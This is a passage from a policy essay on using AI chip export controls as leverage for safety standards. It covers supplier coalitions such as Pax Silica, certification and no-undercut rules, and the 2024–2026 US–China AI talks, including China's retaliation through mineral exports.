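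The National reports that Helberg did mention danger, describing it as threats to infrastructure and cyber security, and said Washington was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners did not come under attack. But Washington was acting alone. Its order against Anthropic, thirteen days before the summit, had also shut out citizens of the countries that were about to sign. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that access abroad to the more widely used of the two models returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

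The group has other weaknesses as a basis for conditions on chip exports. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and fault it for leaving out Canada and Mexico, though he still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Canada's absence would matter for safety because Cohere, one of the few foreign developers with a published safety framework, is Canadian.

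Companies seem to respond to what the group might ask of them. Middle East AI News reports that in February 2026 G42 announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance demands. If members later agreed on a testing standard, some buyers might adopt it early to protect their chip supply.

### What joint control costs

Negotiating joint conditions takes time. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the structure of their organisation within six months of a summit, and three years later no such body exists. The IAEA opened in 1957 but agreed its model text on inspections only in the early 1970s. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades, but argues that governments can start with steps they have other reasons to take, such as tracking chips. This is a reasonable answer for security, but it means the safety condition comes last,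 possibly after other suppliers have reduced the leverage behind it.

Standards may also settle at what the most reluctant supplier will accept. The certification plan sets minimum standards, so a supplier could ask more of its own buyers. But if the United States demanded four months of testing and a second supplier demanded only the agreed two, Tarn would probably buy from the second. Export-control groups address this with a "no undercut" rule, under which members agree not to approve a sale that another has refused. Trager and colleagues propose adopting the same rule. It works only if members report their refusals to each other and agree on what counts as the same sale.

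Vetoes could do more damage to enforcement than to the standards. If suspension needs every member's consent, a single friendly member could block Merrow's suspension. Trager and colleagues discuss weighted voting and permanent seats for the leading states, and note that the IAEA reserves places on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. They admit that these arrangements favour powerful states, but say those states might otherwise stay out. Their better answer is to make the penalty automatic. Each member's law would already ban sales to any state that loses its certificate, so a government that wanted to keep selling would have to change the rules or risk its own certificate.

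That would penalise a member for selling anyway, which the nuclear suppliers never managed to do when Russia shipped fuel to India. It would also make a key state's departure more serious. Trager and colleagues warn that if one left, others might follow until only a weaker agreement survived, or none. The United States is the obvious candidate to leave, because the plan would penalise large and small suppliers alike by restricting their access to markets, and a large supplier could better withstand the loss.

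Poorer states might see the arrangement as a way for rich ones to keep control of AI. Belfield concedes that people make this complaint about the nuclear treaty, and that Gulf buyers without strong AI regulation could resent losing access. He replies that the United States already restricts chips worldwide, and that his plan at least gives excluded states a way in. That reply is weaker for the Emirates now that they can buy chips without meeting any published safety standard.

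In return, O'Keefe would let members choose from benefits that could include subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. He wants the recipients to lead in deciding which benefits would attract them, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment on his proposal, asks what the leading countries would gain by sharing and warns that recipients could give nothing back or use the technology against those countries.

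Both worries are smaller if the suppliers can withdraw the benefit. A state that leaves the agreement keeps the chips and model weights it has already received, as O'Keefe warns, but it loses hosted access to a model at once. The threat of losing access also helps deter cheating. In the example with one supplier and *s* at 0.6, Tarn loses 7.2 by cheating, which is 0.8 too little to deter it. If Tarn would also lose access worth just 0.2 a year to it after a breach, that would make up the difference without a second supplier.

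### One state starts and others join

One state could start alone and let others join later. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could set up the certification scheme it proposes and use trade to draw in others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that export controls also help by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must take part in a later agreement.

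They also describe how the first state could lose interest in the later agreement. If strong controls and good security around model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could regulate frontier AI through domestic law and might not need international cooperation, at least for a while. A government in that position would have little reason to give its partners a vote, even though that is when it could get the best terms for a joint system.

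The first state could commit in advance to limits on its own condition. Suppose Congress made Alder publish and follow a safety framework, and BIS then asked the same of Tarn. BIS could commit in its rule to accept a certificate from an international body once, say, three supplier states had joined, and to let the unilateral condition expire after five years if they had not. Tarn's government would know that it was not accepting permanent supervision from Washington. The other suppliers would have a date to work towards and a standard that American companies already met.

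Supplier states could begin with a shared chip registry, since both Trager and colleagues and Belfield propose one and it would also serve security. Avellar examines checks on where chips are and who uses them, which governments could introduce within about a year. If the states then accepted one another's inspection reports, they would get practice in judging evidence together before they had to do so to decide on a suspension. They could then set testing standards for the largest training runs, which only a few companies would have to meet.

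The expiry date would be the hard part to get through Congress, because the allies could end an American rule simply by waiting. Without an expiry date, the allies would have to trust the United States to share the powers to set conditions, judge breaches and impose penalties after holding them for years.

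## Should chip controls be part of AI safety talks between the United States and China?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, to hold further talks and, according to Washington, to keep humans involved in military decisions. By both governments' accounts, none of these agreements traded chips for safety commitments. But Washington has eased technology controls to get rare-earth metals from China, and it can't trade the same concession again for a promise about how Chinese companies develop AI.

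### Four positions

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes using the threat of controls in the negotiations. Goldstein and Salib wrote it after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI. They argue that China won't accept an agreement on pace that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that limits developers in both countries. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up the throttling in return. Their earlier proposal, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), was more conciliatory and called for both countries to back a single laboratory.

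McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, wants tighter chip controls but would keep them out of safety talks with China. He thinks China sees the talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. In his view, if China fell far behind and came to see American AI as a serious threat, it might accept limits on itself in exchange for even modest limits on the United States. He rejects both loosening the controls in the hope that China keeps its word and waiting for a disaster to frighten China into an agreement, although he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first crisis and test-ban agreements only nine months after the Cuban missile crisis.

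A third position is that safety and trade should be kept separate because the dangers cross borders. In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues against trading chip access or tariff truces for safety promises. She argues that each government should instead see enough of the other's fears and precautions that suspicion doesn't push it to rush. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his own modest approach "AI safety in parallel".

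MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep export controls out of the talks. They propose that technical experts exchange methods, without binding commitments, for testing models and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. They also favour relaxing the controls, but as a separate policy. MacCarthy calls the controls "a policy of the past" in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026).

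Goldstein and Salib would make the controls part of the bargain. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would too, but as a US concession. According to the news site Domino Theory, he thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

| Position | Chip controls | Part of the safety talks? | What is supposed to move China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | Threaten to throttle | Yes, as a threat | Fear of being held back, and a deal that also slows the United States |
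| McGuire | Tighten | No | A large American lead |
| Thorbecke | Don't trade them for safety promises | No | Self-interest, once each side can see what the other is doing |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Relax | No | Shared technical problems |
| Mallaby | Loosen | Yes, as a payment | Relief from the controls |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire says that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that both delegations should include senior officials as well as technical experts. The chip controls were already in force, and the Chinese delegation cared enough about them to complain. This suggests that Washington had leverage but didn't offer to trade it, although an opinion piece in Townhall says the talks produced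 nothing because there was no leverage.

Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States widened its chip controls the next month, so it evidently hadn't eased them in exchange for the agreement. McGuire calls the nuclear promise sensible but doubts that it is a model for harder agreements, because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

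At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the presidents agreed to start a new dialogue, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He also told CNBC that China would not be having the same discussions if it were ahead. That seems to support McGuire, but Beijing's agreement to the talks doesn't show that pressure changed its mind, because McGuire himself says it had long wanted them.

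The United States and China wanted different things from the September summit in Washington. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post citing reports by Nikkei and Reuters, says the Americans asked for help against AI-directed cyberattacks and for laboratories to share information about threats. They also wanted to discuss distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which they accuse Chinese companies of doing with American models. China wanted looser export controls.

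Neither side got much from the talks between President Trump and President Xi. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed on the incident channel and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would keep its lead. According to the Jakarta Post's *China's art of trade* (2026), the two sides discussed tariff cuts on goods such as toys and poultry but did not negotiate over advanced chips or rare earths. The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, although Chinese negotiators had sought one or two years, according to *Gung-Ho Diplomacy* (Farquharson, 2026).

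On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its remote access rule. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as designed to tighten weak controls without antagonising China too much. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but the summit went ahead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says China's official summary called the talks "positive and constructive" and promised greater cooperation on AI. The US government had not yet published its own.

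Bessent added the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' summary of the Chinese readout doesn't mention this promise. Neither account mentions a commitment by developers to test models or hold back dangerous ones.

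The week before the summit, MacCarthy predicted that the dialogue would survive the Nvidia scandal. That forecast proved more accurate than Thorbecke's view that the scandal had ended already faint hopes for the talks. The summit also suggests that Washington can tighten controls and keep talking, as McGuire recommends. But a promise about military decisions has little effect on Chinese AI companies, and the talks have not yet dealt with a demand that would slow them down.

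### Would China accept second place?

McGuire thinks the United States and China can't reach an effective agreement while China believes it can catch up. Goldstein and Salib think an effective agreement is impossible if China has to promise never to catch up. Both views could be right. If so, pressure might persuade China to negotiate, but it would sign only if the terms gave it a way to catch up.

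Those terms depend on what "slowing down" means. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. If both countries halved their pace, the gap in ability would stay the same, but China would need about thirteen months to reach the current American level. If they instead capped the capability or size of models, American developers would stop at the cap and Chinese developers could catch up.

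The leader would therefore prefer an equal slowdown, and the follower would prefer a ceiling. Trump's remarks in September ruled out both. If Washington won't limit its own companies, threatening to slow China down can't produce the mutual deal that Goldstein and Salib want, because only China would slow down.

ChinaTalk's analysis also questions whether the United States needs China's agreement before it slows down. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories seem to recover roughly half of that lead by distilling American models. If American companies held back new models for six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the American lead might hardly change.

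ChinaTalk concludes that American regulation may not require a deal with Beijing. Its figures rest on limited evidence about how much distillation helps, and its case would be weaker if Chinese laboratories learned to do without American models. If the conclusion is right, Washington doesn't have to offer China concessions on chips in order to regulate developers such as Alder. It would still need some way to influence Chinese developers, whose models could be dangerous even if they were a year behind American ones.

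### Could either side take its concession back?

In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) recommended selling the H200 in limited numbers and using each shipment as leverage, because Washington can't recall chips it has already shipped. He noted that Trump seemed to have announced the sales without getting anything from China in return. Exchanging each shipment for a safety commitment would have been closer to the kind of linkage recommended in theory, since China did not yet have the chips.

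However, a concession that Washington can easily withdraw is worth less to Beijing, which was already holding back H200 imports to avoid depending on the United States.

China seems to value other kinds of relief more. Tech Trenches reports that China has asked for access to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Imported memory would help Huawei make more of its own AI chips, whereas finished Nvidia chips compete with them. Chinese companies could also stockpile memory, as they did before the December 2024 controls. The concession most likely to interest Beijing would therefore be hard to reverse and would weaken Washington's future threats. If the United States did offer memory in return for safety commitments, it would make sense to supply small amounts and start with commitments that inspectors could check.

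### Does pressure change Beijing's view of the risk?

Anthropic argued in a policy memo in May that if Chinese models caught up, companies and governments on both sides would feel more pressure to cut corners. Paul Triolo, a consultant, replied that publicly portraying Chinese progress as illicit would make technical safety talks harder (Domino Theory reports both views). AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that reassuring Beijing about American intentions would give Beijing more room to take precautions.

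Chinese officials seem to suspect the motive behind safety proposals. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. In July President Xi said AI must always stay under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Using chip controls to back a demand for safety testing would pursue a goal he supports through a method he opposes.

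China's interest in AI safety has nevertheless grown. Its researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety evaluation results alongside a release in the past year. MacCarthy reported in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, partly because its leaders fear that the United States could use them in attacks.

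That last change supports part of McGuire's argument, because fear of American attack seems to have made Beijing more willing to restrict its own developers. But Beijing did so through its own rules, without a deal. Export controls are also hard to credit for any of this, since Washington tightened and loosened them several times during the same period. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that the new curbs were slowing Chinese progress within weeks, but finds little sign that China wants to manage AI jointly with the United States. McGuire would reply that the gap has not yet grown enough. His strategy could take years to test, and China would be building its own chip industry in the meantime.

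### Who could check the promises?

McGuire says that an agreement with China today would be impossible to verify and that China has a poor record on arms control. He expects better compliance once the American lead is larger, because Beijing would fear that superior American AI would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate. That might deter some breaches, but it would leave American intelligence services to do the checking. China would have no comparable way to check American laboratories, so it would have little reason to trust a mutual limit.

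*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspections that check compliance also expose secrets, and states sometimes prefer an arms race to that exposure. It sees more hope for a treaty on superintelligence, because avoiding a race to build it might be worth so much that states would accept a high risk of leaks. This depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is close and dangerous. Trump has started using the word "superintelligence" without accepting the need to slow down, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first.

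Thorbecke, MacCarthy and Schonander largely avoid the problem because they ask for information instead of limits. If Chinese experts describe their tests and American experts learn something, the exchange is useful even if nobody promises anything. The exchange might also lead a company to test more carefully. But it gives neither government a way to respond if the other's companies test badly, and that is the purpose of tying chips to safety commitments.

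These considerations favour leaving chip controls out of the technical talks now under way. But if the two governments ever negotiate limits on AI development, the controls would be hard to exclude, because they help determine how far behind China would be when the limits took effect.

### China's minerals

China can link issues too, answering pressure on one issue with pressure on another, which can be called counter-linkage. It dominates the supply of several materials that American industry needs, including rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets for cars and weapons.

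In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use these materials. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36 per cent of its antimony, according to US government estimates cited in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. In 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by adding controls on rare earths, and these controls reduced supplies to other countries as well as to the United States.

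By late May 2025 Washington had blocked sales of chip-design software and aircraft parts to China, but it soon relaxed those restrictions as part of trade negotiations. Officials argued that the United States needed such deals to get rare-earth magnets, according to Today Headline's *U.S.-China chip war*. Washington then allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China during the same truce. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets the H20 reversal as an implicit admission that China's pressure was working, though it also attributes the decision to Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's taste for deals.

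The exchange was more explicit in October 2025, when the presidents met in South Korea. The United States suspended its rule extending the blacklist to subsidiaries, and China paused its latest rare-earth restrictions. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a "freeze-for-freeze" agreement. China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

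That deadline came eight days after the Shenzhen summit, so China could have retaliated against the new chip rule by letting the suspension lapse. It had reason to object, because the Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. The Commerce Ministry also said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. But on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension to 10 January.

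Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that China was being patient while American agencies worked out what they wanted. China also had other reasons for restraint, as Trump had just lobbied for Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive, which pleased those in Beijing who want more chip sales, and Xi faces an important party congress next year. China might not show the same restraint if faced with a demand that Chinese companies slow their AI development.

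Counter-linkage, such as China cutting off minerals in retaliation, makes a single supplier's threat less credible. Suppose, for illustration, that Washington would gain 4 units of benefit from punishing China for breaking a safety promise and lose 10 from a mineral cut-off. It will punish China only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 40 per cent. If stockpiles and new mines reduced the loss to 5, it could accept a chance of up to 80 per cent. The same mechanism helps to explain why Washington has backed down from China.

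A group of suppliers could share mineral stockpiles and promise to help any member that lost its supply. The 2025 shortages gave other countries a reason to want this, since they suffered from a dispute they had not started. But Beijing could offer minerals to whichever member was most willing to sell it chips or chipmaking equipment. China's leverage will shrink if its customers find other sources, just as American leverage will if Chinese chips improve.

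Washington is already using part of its leverage to keep minerals coming from China. The suspension of the minerals ban, the pause on further rare-earth controls and the tariff relief are all due to expire on 10 January 2027. If American negotiators also asked for safety commitments in return for chips, they would have to decide whether they wanted those commitments more than the minerals, since their Chinese counterparts could make them choose.
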